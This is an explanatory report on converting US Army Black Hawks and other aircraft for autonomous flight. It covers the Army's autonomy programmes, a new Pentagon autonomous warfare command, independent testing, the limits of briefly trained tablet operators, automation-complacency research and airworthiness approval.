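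DARPA's statement that DEVCOM will use the H-60Mx Black Hawk as a "flying laboratory" fits the Army's plans better than its statement that the helicopter has gone to the Army for "advanced operational testing". The Army says test pilots and engineers will fly the helicopter over the following months to find out how well people can control it from the ground and how it performs by itself in complex missions. Brigadier General David Phillips, an Army acquisition official, said in Defense Daily's *Army's Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75* that the Army would develop the interfaces between the autonomy software and the flight controls, and work out which sensors to carry. This is developmental testing, because the Army is still choosing sensors and an operational test needs a configuration close to the one that troops will get.

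### SAFE and the rest of the fleet

The H-60Mx is the main testbed for the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler (SAFE), a programme to develop a "universal and scalable autonomy kit" for the Army's entire Black Hawk fleet and for future aircraft. The Army describes that fleet as "hundreds" of helicopters, although the total is more than two thousand. It may be counting only the newer models it intends to keep.

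The Army gave no budget, schedule or number of conversions for SAFE when it announced the handover. Neither DARPA's $6 million, which was for a single helicopter, nor the $43 million awarded to Sikorsky in August 2025 is a SAFE budget. According to Aviation Today's *Army Accepts First Optionally-Piloted Black Hawk* (2026), the Sikorsky award covers engineering work on the airframe, a "digital backbone" and the integration of launched effects, which are small drones that a larger aircraft releases in flight. Public accounts of the H-60Mx from the spring of 2026 contain test plans but no test results. Military Times called the helicopter the start of a "potentially larger initiative".

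Rich Benton, who runs Sikorsky, told Defense Daily that he did not necessarily foresee "a world where all Black Hawks are flying autonomously". He expected the tests to help the Army decide how many helicopters to retrofit or buy with the kit. Sikorsky is not neutral, since Lockheed Martin's *BLACK HAWK® Next* promotes MATRIX as support for SAFE, while the Army has not committed to MATRIX as the fleet's kit. When Defense Daily asked about the Army's next tiltrotor, the MV-75, Benton declined to speak for the Army about which technology it would choose.

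To be "universal," the system must also work on helicopters with mechanical controls, which make up most of the fleet. The H-60Mx already had fly-by-wire controls when it received the MATRIX mission manager. Sikorsky says its system is compatible with every Black Hawk model, according to FlightGlobal's *Near Earth Autonomy plans additional test flights of UH-60L autonomous demonstrator*. But replacing a helicopter's control system is a much bigger job than adding a computer and sensors, and tests on the H-60Mx will not show what it would cost to do this on hundreds of helicopters.

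The U.S. Army intends to keep the UH-60M well beyond 2050, and its *Army Seeks Industry Input on Black Hawk Modernization and Sustainment Program* lists autonomy among the capabilities it would like to add. The work could be done on a proposed commercial line that, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches UH-60M Black Hawk modification initiative*, would overhaul and upgrade 12 to 24 UH-60Ms a year. The upgrades named include navigation, infrared countermeasures and fuel tanks, but no autonomy kit. The Army could add one later, because it plans to develop and test new equipment under separate contracts. *Strategic Planning for Modernizing the Black Hawk Using Model-Based Systems Engineering*, a 2026 presentation, favours this approach, adding technology in phases rather than through one long development cycle. Even so, at 12 to 24 a year, 500 helicopters would take between 21 and 42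 years to pass through the line.

### Cargo conversions and other retrofits

The Army's second route is to convert surplus helicopters. It plans to dispose of hundreds of UH-60Ls, and Near Earth's RUC-60 would turn some of them into uncrewed cargo carriers. The contract dates from April 2025. FlightGlobal reports that the Army provided $15 million, whereas Flying's *Army Partners to Automate UH-60L Black Hawk* describes a $15 million effort that the Army and the companies fund together. The funding split affects how much of the risk Near Earth and Honeywell carry.

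In the summer of 2025 the partners tested the flight computers, sensors and controls, then completed an automated flight that included take-off and landing. In 2026 they made cross-country flights and landed on unprepared ground, then made the obstacle-avoidance flights in November with safety pilots aboard. They used a privately owned demonstrator for all these tests and flights. Ryan reports that Near Earth plans more demonstrations in 2027. The Army is paying for development, but its own crews have not yet put the helicopter through an operational test.

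A third use for old Black Hawks is planned in Texas, where a state-sponsored testbed at the Texas A&M University System will use modified UH-60Ls to find out whether autonomous aircraft are worth having for fighting wildfires. Firefighting would expose the kits to smoke, turbulence and poor visibility on many flights, though without an enemy, so it could also produce useful evidence for the military.

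Sikorsky has gone further with its U-Hawk, a UH-60L without a cockpit. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the company had removed the pilots' and crew chief's stations at its own expense and planned flight tests in 2026. The U-Hawk is therefore not an optionally piloted aircraft. Removing the cockpit frees space for cargo, but it also takes away the safety pilot, the usual protection during early tests of new software. Sikorsky has to rely on what it learned from helicopters that still had a safety pilot.

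The Army may also have 215 UH-72A Lakotas, which are light twin-engined helicopters, to spare. Judson (2025), in *Back to basics*, reported that the Army was preparing to retire the Lakota as its primary basic trainer. By October 2026 Airbus and the Army were discussing four options for these aircraft, including converting them to fly autonomously on logistics and strike missions, according to Aviation Week's *Four Options Emerge For U.S. Army UH-72A Trainer Future*. The rules on weapons would apply to aircraft converted for strike, but not to an unarmed cargo conversion. The conversion is still a proposal, but Airbus already flies an uncrewed relative of the Lakota, which gives it a head start.

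The MQ-72C is one of three competitors in the US Marine Corps' Aerial Logistics Connector programme. According to FlightGlobal, the others are Sikorsky's UH-60A and a Leonardo AW139 that Near Earth and Honeywell are modifying. The competition could be more informative than separate demonstrations if the Marine Corps tests all three aircraft with the same loads, landing sites and failures.

Fixed-wing retrofits are easier in one respect, because aeroplanes usually land on surveyed runways. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, announced in December 2023 that it had flown a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engined cargo aeroplane, with nobody aboard. Merlin, a Boston company, won a contract in 2024 worth up to $105 million to develop its autonomy system for US Special Operations Command's C-130J, a large transport aircraft. Merlin's work begins with reducing the crew, so its first results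 will concern how software and pilots share a cockpit.

An older programme, the uncrewed K-MAX helicopter, got further than any of these. Kaman had designed the K-MAX for a single pilot, and Lockheed Martin converted it for uncrewed flight. The US Marine Corps used two of them to haul cargo in Afghanistan from December 2011 to May 2014. They moved about 4.5 million pounds of supplies, and one crashed in June 2013. The Marine Corps never went on to field a fleet. Even after a successful trial in a war zone, an aircraft needs yearly funding and a unit that wants it to become a fielded capability.

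### Outside the United States

European armed forces have concentrated on naval helicopters. Britain's Proteus, a technology demonstrator that Leonardo built for the Royal Navy, first flew in January 2026. It was uncrewed from the start. France's VSR700 is closer to a conversion, because Airbus derived it from a two-seat civil helicopter, the Cabri G2. It took off from and landed on a French frigate in trials in 2023. Both aircraft are much smaller than a Black Hawk, and neither addresses the problem of delivering several tonnes of cargo to an unsurveyed field.

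China has converted transports and fighters into uncrewed aircraft. The FH-98, an uncrewed cargo version of the Y-5B biplane, first flew in 2018. Western analysts have reported for years that China turns retired J-6 fighters into drones, and China displayed one at an air show in Changchun in September 2025. The fighters may well be in service, but a drone that flies one way to a target has to do much less than a helicopter that must land beside friendly troops and return. There is little public evidence on how reliable either conversion is.

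As of December 2026, the aircraft stand roughly as follows.

| Aircraft | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sikorsky's UH-60A | Company demonstration, with government support | Uncrewed flights in 2022, tablet flights since |
| H-60Mx | Developmental test | With DEVCOM since March 2026 |
| RUC-60 | Company demonstration during Army-funded development | Flights with safety pilots aboard |
| U-Hawk | Prototype | Flight tests planned for 2026 |
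| MQ-72C | Company demonstration | Competing for a Marine Corps programme |
| UH-72A trainers | Proposal | Talks between Airbus and the Army |
| Reliable Robotics' Caravan | Company demonstration | Uncrewed flight in 2023 |
| Merlin's C-130J system | Development | Special Operations Command contract |
| K-MAX | Extended trial in combat, now over | Afghanistan, 2011–2014 |
| Proteus | Government-funded demonstrator | First flight in 2026 |
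| VSR700 | Naval trials | Frigate landings in 2023 |
| FH-98 | Flown, military status unclear | First flight in 2018 |
| J-6 drones | Probably in service | Analysts' reports, public display |

### Danger, money and people

The first argument for flying helicopters without crews is the danger from modern air defences. FlightGlobal describes battlefields saturated with precision-guided weapons, where commanders might send an uncrewed aircraft on flights they would judge too dangerous for a crew. Benton believes this threat will speed adoption, because autonomy gives "a safer outcome" than risking lives.

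He is right about the crew, but a Black Hawk without one is no harder to shoot down. If commanders order flights they would previously have refused, the Army could lose more helicopters while losing fewer people. Whether that is a good trade depends on the price of the aircraft, the urgency of the load, and the added risk to bystanders on the ground and any casualty aboard.

A surplus UH-60L is much cheaper to risk than a new helicopter because the Army already owns it and would otherwise discard it. In September 2026 the Army ordered 16 new UH-60Ms for $234 million, according to Shephard's *New US Army UH-60M Black Hawk order bridges uncertain path to MV-75*. That is about $14.6 million each, though the contract's final terms were still open. But the UH-60L is an old machine that still needs mechanics, engines and rotor blades. The conversion kit saves the cost of a crew, but no public figure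 for the price of a conversion allows a comparison with a purpose-built cargo drone, which would need no cockpit, seats or crew protection.

The Army plans to spend much less on conventional helicopters. *FY2027 Weapons*, the Department of War's guide to its budget request, lists $74.4 million for the Black Hawk in fiscal 2027, down from $1,102.1 million the year before. Spending on the MV-75 would rise from $1,530.6 million to $2,267.8 million. Congress has not yet decided whether to accept the cuts. The Senate Armed Services Committee accepted them, while House committees proposed restoring money for Black Hawks and Chinooks, according to Defense Daily's *SASC's FY '27 NDAA Sticks With Army's Plan For Legacy Aviation Procurement*. *Sikorsky, US Army agree flexible Black Hawk production contract* (Swagath, 2026) describes the order for 16 helicopters as the start of a new kind of production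 agreement, so more orders may follow.

The Army also plans to cut thousands of aviation posts in fiscal 2026 and 2027 while it expands autonomous systems, according to AVweb's *Army Receives First Optionally Piloted Black Hawk*. Political Bytes (2026), a news digest, puts the figure at roughly 6,500 active-duty posts, including pilots, flight crews and maintainers.

The Army will cut these posts by the end of fiscal 2027, before the technology that might justify the cuts is ready. At that point the H-60Mx may still be in developmental testing, and the RUC-60 will have only just begun to fly without a crew. If the Army then has too few pilots for its crewed helicopters, commanders will have a reason to use the kits early, regardless of the test results. Autonomy is a weaker explanation for the loss of maintainers, since a helicopter without a crew has just as many parts that wear out and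 may have fewer people on hand to notice a new vibration.

The shift to uncrewed aircraft began before these cuts. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Army's 2024 restructuring ended or delayed three acquisition programmes and redirected about $7 billion in planned spending. The Army decided to rely on uncrewed systems for some reconnaissance and attack missions. Those missions differ from cargo flights and mostly involve different aircraft, so the decision is evidence of the Army's general direction but does not show that a retrofitted Black Hawk is the right choice for supply.

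### Project Agincourt and the new command

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the armed forces' separate drone efforts. Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to create it. Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who previously developed unmanned systems.

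Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on their memo of 30 November two days after they issued it. It sets these dates:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on acquisition powers and "service-like authorities" |
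| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Initial operational capability here refers to the headquarters and will not mean that any particular aircraft has passed a test. The command also needs authorisation in law because it would be a new unified combatant command. Under the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has if Congress delays.

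Those powers would support what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", which brings companies and military units together and moves buying decisions closer to the front line. In a letter of 19 October, MeriTalk reports, West and Strasiser promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. Commanders in different regions could choose different mixes of equipment.

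It is unclear how far any of this will apply to retrofitted helicopters. The project's leaders talk mostly about large numbers of cheap, adaptable systems, which Hegseth compared to the longbow. SAFE and the RUC-60 are Army efforts backed by Army offices. Still, a command with money and a mandate to move supplies without crews would be an obvious customer for a converted Black Hawk.

### What would happen to independent testing

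For major programmes, US law requires an operational test before full-rate production and largely bars the contractor's staff from taking part. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the armed services, oversees those tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The office therefore has less capacity to follow Project Agincourt than it would have had before the cuts.

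West and Strasiser would answer that their approach involves more testing, and earlier. They wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat. Their argument is a good one, because in the traditional sequence ordinary troops may first use an aircraft only after its design is settled, when changes are expensive. A platoon that tried a RUC-60 next month would quickly discover whether it recognised a hand signal, and Near Earth could change the software before the Army bought anything. Jamming and air defences also change quickly in war, so a careful test can be out of date by the time its report appears.

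The difficulty is that a competition is good at finding the best performer of the day and poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a helicopter completes 20 competition flights without a serious failure. If each flight independently carries a probability p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)²⁰

Twenty perfect flights are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a serious failure on about 14% of flights, or one in seven, because an aircraft with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing all twenty without one. An independent tester can ask for more flights or choose the conditions most likely to expose a weakness, such as a thin cable in poor light. A company trying to win a competition has a strong incentive to avoid such conditions.

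Combat is an even worse place to collect this kind of evidence. Units send the aircraft where they need it, keep patchy records and may never recover the wreck, so investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from enemy fire. Learning from losses is reasonable with a small, cheap drone that carries nobody, but a loaded Black Hawk can weigh about ten tonnes, so learning from its crashes would also endanger people on the ground.

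The new command would also raise the question of who decides whether an aircraft passes its tests. The Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command now run their own programmes. A single headquarters could pool their failure records, hold every maker to the same trials, and spare each service from discovering the same fault for itself. But if that headquarters also writes the requirement, buys the aircraft and has to show results by a fixed date, its testers will work for the person with the strongest interest in a pass. A test director who reported outside the command, and who could publish unfavourable results or at least send them to Congress, would remove much of that conflict. The law's strictest requirements may not remove it, because they cover major programmes, and a purchase of a few dozen kits could fall below the threshold.

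Congress can write such a safeguard into the law that creates the command. If Hegseth instead builds the command from delegated powers, Congress loses its easiest chance to add the safeguard, although it still controls funding. MeriTalk notes that the October letter gave no start date for operational testing.

The memo's first deadline may affect the sergeant with the tablet sooner than any of this. A robotics career field normally brings a syllabus, a qualification and instructors who can fail trainees. The services would then have to decide how much an operator needs to know about helicopters before supervising one.

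## What a briefly trained operator can supervise

After less than an hour of instruction, the sergeant in Michigan could send a Black Hawk where he wanted it. But when software does the flying, much of the operator's job is to notice when something is going wrong, and the Michigan flights provide little evidence of how well a briefly trained operator can do this.

### Northern Strike 25-2

Northern Strike is a training exercise for US reserve forces and their allies. The organisers expected about 7,500 participants in August 2025, according to Stephan's *DARPA tests autonomous UH-60M Black Hawk at Northern Strike 25-2* (2025). The Black Hawk took part for about a week, according to AUSA's *Soldier Flies Unmanned Black Hawk in Aviation First*. Sikorsky brought the helicopter in partnership with DARPA and the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency. The agency was there to test new systems for combat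 search and rescue, according to the State of Michigan's *Northern Strike returns to Michigan* (2025). That helps explain why a cargo demonstration also included a medical evacuation.

Lockheed Martin divides the flights into three exercises. The first was the resupply mission that the sergeant ran from a Coast Guard boat 70 nautical miles away. It delivered Class 1 supplies (food and water). Soldiers aboard the helicopter then made two parachute drops from different altitudes while it circled over Lake Huron.

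Accounts differ on what the Black Hawk dropped. Military Times' *Guardsman learns to fly autonomous Black Hawk in less than an hour* describes airborne troops jumping, while The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise* reports that soldiers released payloads. Payloads are more likely, because Lockheed Martin counts the parachute drop among three types of cargo delivery. The difference matters for judging the operator's task, since a wrong height or position could kill a parachutist but would usually result only in lost cargo.

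In the second exercise, the helicopter held a hover while soldiers underneath hooked on a 2,900-pound water tank. This was the first time the aircraft had picked up an external load in flight under autonomous control. In the third exercise, it made six more hovering hookups to carry launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket system, to another landing zone. That exercise ended with the simulated medical evacuation, in which soldiers moved a patient to a piloted Black Hawk standing tail to tail with the first. Lockheed Martin calls the soldier who commanded this from inside the helicopter "untrained". That could mean a second person with no instruction at all or the same sergeant with no aviation background.

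The hookups are the strongest part of the demonstration. Ramsey Bentley, a Sikorsky business development director, told The War Zone that pilots need years to become good at sling loads, because they hover over a point they cannot see while a crew chief leans out and guides them. The sergeant only had to ask for a ten-foot hover. Bentley also said that people on the ground had found the automated hover steadier than a pilot's. He gave no measurements, but the claim is believable because software is good at holding a position.

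The War Zone reports that a safety pilot was aboard the Black Hawk for every sortie, because the exercise took place in domestic airspace, where strict federal rules limit uncrewed flight. The Watch's *Pilot-optional UH-60 Black Hawk tested at U.S. military exercise* (2025) gives the same explanation. When Lockheed Martin announced the flights, The Aviationist's *U.S. Soldier Takes Control of Autonomous Black Hawk During Northern Strike 25-2* (2025) called it unclear whether safety pilots had been in the cockpit.

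So when Lockheed Martin writes that the helicopter flew "fully under the control of an actual warfighter", it means the sergeant gave all the instructions while a qualified pilot sat ready to overrule them. The company says soldiers attached the water tank "without pilot intervention", but does not say this about the other flights.

The company also left out most of what a reader would need to judge the operator:

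- how many mistakes the sergeant made, and how often Sikorsky's staff helped him
- whether the safety pilot ever took the controls or gave advice
- how a trained pilot, or a second untrained soldier, did on the same tasks
- what the weather was like, and whether anyone introduced a fault to see if he would notice
- what the training covered, and who chose him for it

Bentley gave a slightly looser figure for the training, "maybe an hour," in Defense Daily's *Army Soldier Operates Sikorsky’s Autonomous Black Hawk For First Time*. Having only one trainee is a bigger limitation than not knowing the exact time. A tester would need 29 operators who all caught a particular fault to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one operator in ten would miss it, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

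Sikorsky's engineers use events like this for a different but sensible purpose, to collect users' comments and improve the software. The Army's tests of the H-60Mx may not fill the gap soon either, because the Army has assigned them to test pilots and engineers, who can find out whether the controls work but not whether a supply sergeant would misread them.

### Earlier trials with short training

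The US Marine Corps had tried much the same thing more than a decade earlier. Sergeant Jessica Wright, a field wireman, landed a helicopter with a tablet at Quantico, Virginia, in March 2014 (Ellis, 2014). She was testing a prototype of the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS), a retrofit kit that the Office of Naval Research developed with Aurora Flight Sciences over five years for $98 million.

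At the programme's final demonstration, in December 2017, a Marine who had never used the system received 15 minutes of training, according to the U.S. Navy's *ONR Announces Successful Final Helicopter Autonomous Flight Demonstration* (2017). The Marine entered the supplies and the destination, and added a no-fly zone at the last moment. The helicopter, a UH-1 "Huey", then chose a different landing site by itself. This is a good division of work because the Marine supplied a fact that the sensors could not have detected, and the software replanned.

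A safety pilot, Jason Jewel, was aboard here too. According to *Marine Corps Shows Off Drone Helicopter for Cargo Ops* (Cox, 2017), he engaged the autopilot on the ground, then radioed the operator that the helicopter was clear to launch. He said that he never had to take over, though a photograph from the day before (Beale, 2017) shows the pilot guarding the cyclic, the stick that tilts the rotor. An experienced helicopter pilot had therefore judged the aircraft fit to fly before the Marine operator pressed anything. The normal AACUS course, designed for people without aviation experience, lasted less than a day, and no course of that length would teach Jewel's part of the job.

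Cox also reports that Marines at the landing site could press a button on the tablet to stop or postpone a landing if they saw a hazard that the helicopter had missed. For some hazards, the operator's location matters more than their knowledge. In the hypothetical cargo flight, a soldier in the field with such a button and 15 minutes of training might have seen the cable and prevented the crash, while a fully qualified pilot 70 nautical miles away could not have seen it.

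The operator in the ALIAS demonstration of October 2018 had a very different background. Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott ran flight testing for an Army aviation research directorate. He flew a modified S-76B, a commercial helicopter, at Fort Eustis, Virginia, using a tablet and new hand controls. According to DARPA (2018), he had first handled the tablet three days earlier and had rehearsed the mission in a simulator. In about an hour he flew low over terrain, took off and landed in confined areas, selected landing zones and avoided wires. The helicopter adjusted one landing to avoid a vehicle. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Pilots Fly Autonomous Sikorsky Helicopter in First-of-its-Kind Demonstration* (2018) says that nobody outside Sikorsky had previously operated this helicopter as an optionally piloted aircraft.

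Ott already knew how to fly and could recognize a bad landing zone when he spent three days learning the interface. His flight is therefore good evidence that MATRIX is easy for pilots to pick up. It is not evidence that flying skill has become unnecessary, though people sometimes cite it alongside the Michigan flights as if both showed this.

### How supervisors of automation fail

None of these demonstrations, as their organisers described them, included an unannounced fault. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, researchers typically give volunteers a simulated aircraft or control room, make the automation fail without warning, and count how many people notice.

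Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a marker and manage fuel while automation watched a set of engine gauges for them and occasionally missed a malfunction. The volunteers caught only about 33% of those misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but they stayed suspicious and caught about 82% when it kept changing. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only job was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

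That last result is partly good news for tablet operators, because a sergeant who only watches one helicopter may do reasonably well, at least for half an hour. But a sergeant who is also unloading crates, answering a radio and looking out for enemy drones is in the same position as the volunteers who missed two failures in three. The second case seems more realistic in the field, since the appeal of a tablet is that a soldier can use it alongside other work.

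Long, uneventful flights also make it hard for operators to stay attentive. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) asked people to supervise simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time, but four of the five best performers were also distracted for more than a third of it. They seem to have coped by checking the screen regularly, which suggests that a good routine for checking it may be more useful than an order to pay attention.

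Overtrust differs from distraction because the operator may be looking at the evidence and still follow the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students in a simulated flight task an automated aid that usually prompted them when an event needed a response. When it gave no prompt, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

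An operator on a boat has no second set of gauges to check the tablet against. If the tablet marks a landing site as suitable, the operator may have only a map and a camera picture for comparison, so overtrust would be harder to resist than it was in the laboratory.

Mode confusion happens when the operator believes the automation is doing one thing but it is doing another. Experience reduces mode confusion but does not eliminate it. *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, 2007) reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during an hour in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at speed and height much more than at the displays that showed the automation's mode. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself, and some who did look at the display did not work out what the change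 meant for the flight.

A tablet is easy to learn because it hides most of these modes, but the helicopter still has them. A helicopter told to hold may resume its delivery or go home when the hold expires. The rules for a lost link add more possible behaviors. MATRIX can also take instructions from different people at different points in a mission. Bentley imagines one operator loading the helicopter and another taking command at the destination. If each thinks the other is in command, neither will be supervising the helicopter.

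People also need time to get back into a task. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A helicopter at 60 m/s covers 114 metres in the shorter time and about 1.5 kilometres in the longer. The comparison is rough, since a tablet operator does not have to steer and only chooses between options such as holding and turning back. But the drivers could already see the road, whereas the operator has to work out the whole situation from a screen.

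Most of the volunteers in these studies were not soldiers, and the automation usually failed far more often than a decent autopilot would. More reliable automation would give operators fewer faults to miss, but each fault would probably surprise them more. The exact percentages will not carry over to a Black Hawk, but the direction of the results probably will, because researchers have found it in both students and professionals.

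### Learning the tablet and learning to judge

Bentley told The War Zone that flying with MATRIX takes "an operator, not a pilot". He appears to be right about giving instructions. A sergeant can learn in an hour to enter a destination, change a route, command a hover and call the helicopter back. These skills are like using a navigation app, and a trainer can check them by watching. Judgement about flying takes longer to learn, and an operator who lacks it may not realise it.

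The operator can read a weather forecast on a screen, but a pilot also knows that a valley can fill with cloud in the hour before dawn, or that wind over a ridge produces sinking air on the far side. The software can measure a slope and reject it. A person who has landed on similar terrain would also wonder why an empty field has a pole at each end and guess, as someone needed to on the hypothetical cargo flight, that a cable runs between them.

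Operating in shared airspace requires coordination with other people. A controller may ask the operator to keep the helicopter south of a road until a medical flight has passed, and an operator who does not know the standard phrases can agree to an instruction without understanding it. At Tullahoma in November, the safety pilots handled this coordination, and Ryan does not mention how much training the operators on the ground had.

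Emergencies are the hardest part to teach quickly, because symptoms are ambiguous and the right response changes with height, load and the terrain below. Suppose the tablet shows falling oil pressure in the main gearbox. The sensor may be faulty, or the gearbox may be minutes from failing. A pilot would check for a second symptom, such as rising temperature, and start looking for a field to land in. The sergeant could press "return", which sounds safe but might be the worst choice if the base is half an hour away.

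A strong counterargument is that pilots make mistakes too, and good automation removes many of them. Sikorsky's chief pilot, Mark Ward, says in The War Zone's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot That Could Revolutionize Flight* that MATRIX will reduce controlled flight into terrain, which he calls the leading cause of helicopter crashes. In these accidents, the crew flies a working helicopter into the ground, often in darkness or cloud. Software with a good terrain map and working lidar should be able to avoid this. It also doesn't get tired, and DARPA points out that it can hold a hover in bad wind, a task that otherwise consumes a pilot's attention.

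On this view, a sergeant with MATRIX should be compared with two tired pilots at three in the morning, and the sergeant might do better. Research gives this some support. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while it worked, but that people with more automation did worse when it failed. This drop was most likely when the automation went beyond presenting information and chose the action, as MATRIX and Captain do.

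So the argument depends on how often the software meets a situation that it cannot handle but a pilot could. Accident records are a poor guide to this. They list the crashes that pilots caused (and later investigators may blame operators in the same way), but nobody files a report when a pilot decides a field looks unsafe and lands in another. The sergeant is enough if such corrections are rare, but if they are common, removing pilots will do more harm than the records suggest. Nobody has published the Black Hawk figures that would settle this. They would be hard to collect, though the safety pilots now flying in these tests could start by noting each time they were tempted to take over.

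A longer course would help with judgement but would not by itself cure overtrust. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concluded that beginners and experts both overtrust automation and that simple practice does not remove the tendency. Practice that includes automation failures works better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people trained on a simulated process-control system. Those who experienced the automation failing during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, although this did not eliminate overtrust.

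If the Army has only an hour to train an operator, it should use part of that hour on a simulator in which the software chooses an unsafe landing site, such as a pond. An operator who has seen that mistake will look at the next landing site more critically than one who has seen ten perfect landings.

A briefly trained operator could plausibly supervise an unarmed cargo flight between surveyed sites, in good weather and closed airspace, with someone at the far end who can stop the landing. Each condition makes up for judgement the operator lacks. The flight in the hypothetical case fails at least one of them, because nobody had surveyed the destination field. If a casualty is aboard, the decision is harder still, because turning away from a doubtful site may lead to a death.

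### One operator, several aircraft

In Michigan, one sergeant directed one helicopter. That takes fewer people than a crew of three, but having one operator supervise several aircraft would reduce staffing per aircraft further. Bentley already describes multiple uncrewed U-Hawks flying ahead of crewed helicopters.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out a standard way to estimate how many machines a person can handle, which they call fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long an aircraft can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need some. Then

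fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each helicopter can fly by itself for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time, the operator can supervise an estimated 9/1 + 1 = 10 aircraft. While the first helicopter flies by itself, the operator can give a minute to each of the nine others before returning to the first.

Real aircraft do not take turns needing attention, although the estimate assumes they do. Suppose instead that each of the ten independently needs attention 10% of the time, which is the same total workload. The chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. That leaves about 26% for two or more at once, so at least one helicopter is waiting for an operator who is busy with another roughly a quarter of the time.

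| Aircraft | Average share of the operator's time needed | Chance that two or more need attention at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 7 | 70% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% |

Even these figures overstate how well the operator would cope, because the calculation ignores the backlog. A helicopter that has to wait still needs its minute of the operator's attention afterwards, and by then another may have joined the queue. With ten aircraft, the operator has no spare time to catch up.

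Experiments also point to a number below the simple estimate. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance was clearly worse with 16, and the results suggested that people start to struggle when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. In the table, operators reach that limit with seven helicopters. Helicopters are also harder to supervise than missiles in one respect, because they have to be landed.

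Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula for operator capacity, including the time an operator spends working out what has happened to an aircraft since last looking at it. Predicted capacity fell by as much as 67%, and loss of awareness caused most of the delay. A cut of that size would reduce a capacity of ten helicopters to about three.

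In the formula, training affects interaction time. If the sergeant needs 3 minutes to understand a problem that an experienced operator would settle in 1, the simple estimate falls from ten aircraft to 9/3 + 1 = 4. If the Army shortens the course to save money, it may have to spend some of the savings on extra operators.

Neglect time also changes during the flight. It could be many minutes in cruise, but on the approach to an unsurveyed field it might be 10 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to look properly at the picture, the limit is 10/20 + 1 = 1.5, or in practice one aircraft. An operator might therefore manage several helicopters as long as they land one at a time. This is easy to schedule on a quiet day but much harder when the enemy starts jamming, because every helicopter is then in trouble at once and the assumption of independence no longer holds. If ten aircraft all need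 a decision at the same time and each decision takes a minute, the last aircraft waits nine minutes, and its software has to manage without the operator until then.

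## How safety is assessed and who accepts the risk

An operator with ten helicopters and a jammed data link has to leave most of them to their software. Whether that is tolerable depends on two decisions made long before take-off. First, engineers grant an airworthiness approval, a formal finding that an aircraft in a stated configuration is safe to fly within stated limits. Second, because some hazards remain, a named official must record a decision to operate despite them. The Pentagon calls this second decision risk acceptance.

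### How the Army approves its own aircraft

The US Army approves its own aircraft, whereas civil regulators approve airliners. The Army's current rules are in *Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems* (2016), usually known as AR 70-62. They cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft and modifications to either, according to *AR 70-62 Airworthiness Qualification of Aircraft Systems*, a summary on AskTOP, a site for Army leaders. The 2007 edition added uncrewed aircraft to the whole process.

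The programme office and the airworthiness engineers first agree which requirements the aircraft must meet and what evidence would show that it meets them. The evidence usually comes first from calculations, then from laboratory rigs, ground runs and cautious flights. If the engineers are satisfied, they issue an airworthiness release, which specifies the aircraft's configuration and the limits on its use. These limits can be narrow. For example, engineers could clear the H-60Mx to fly with test pilots over an empty range but not to carry casualties.

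Much of the safety evidence for the Black Hawk still applies after a conversion, because the engines, gearbox and rotor blades stay the same. But the original approval relied on assumptions that a conversion kit can make false.

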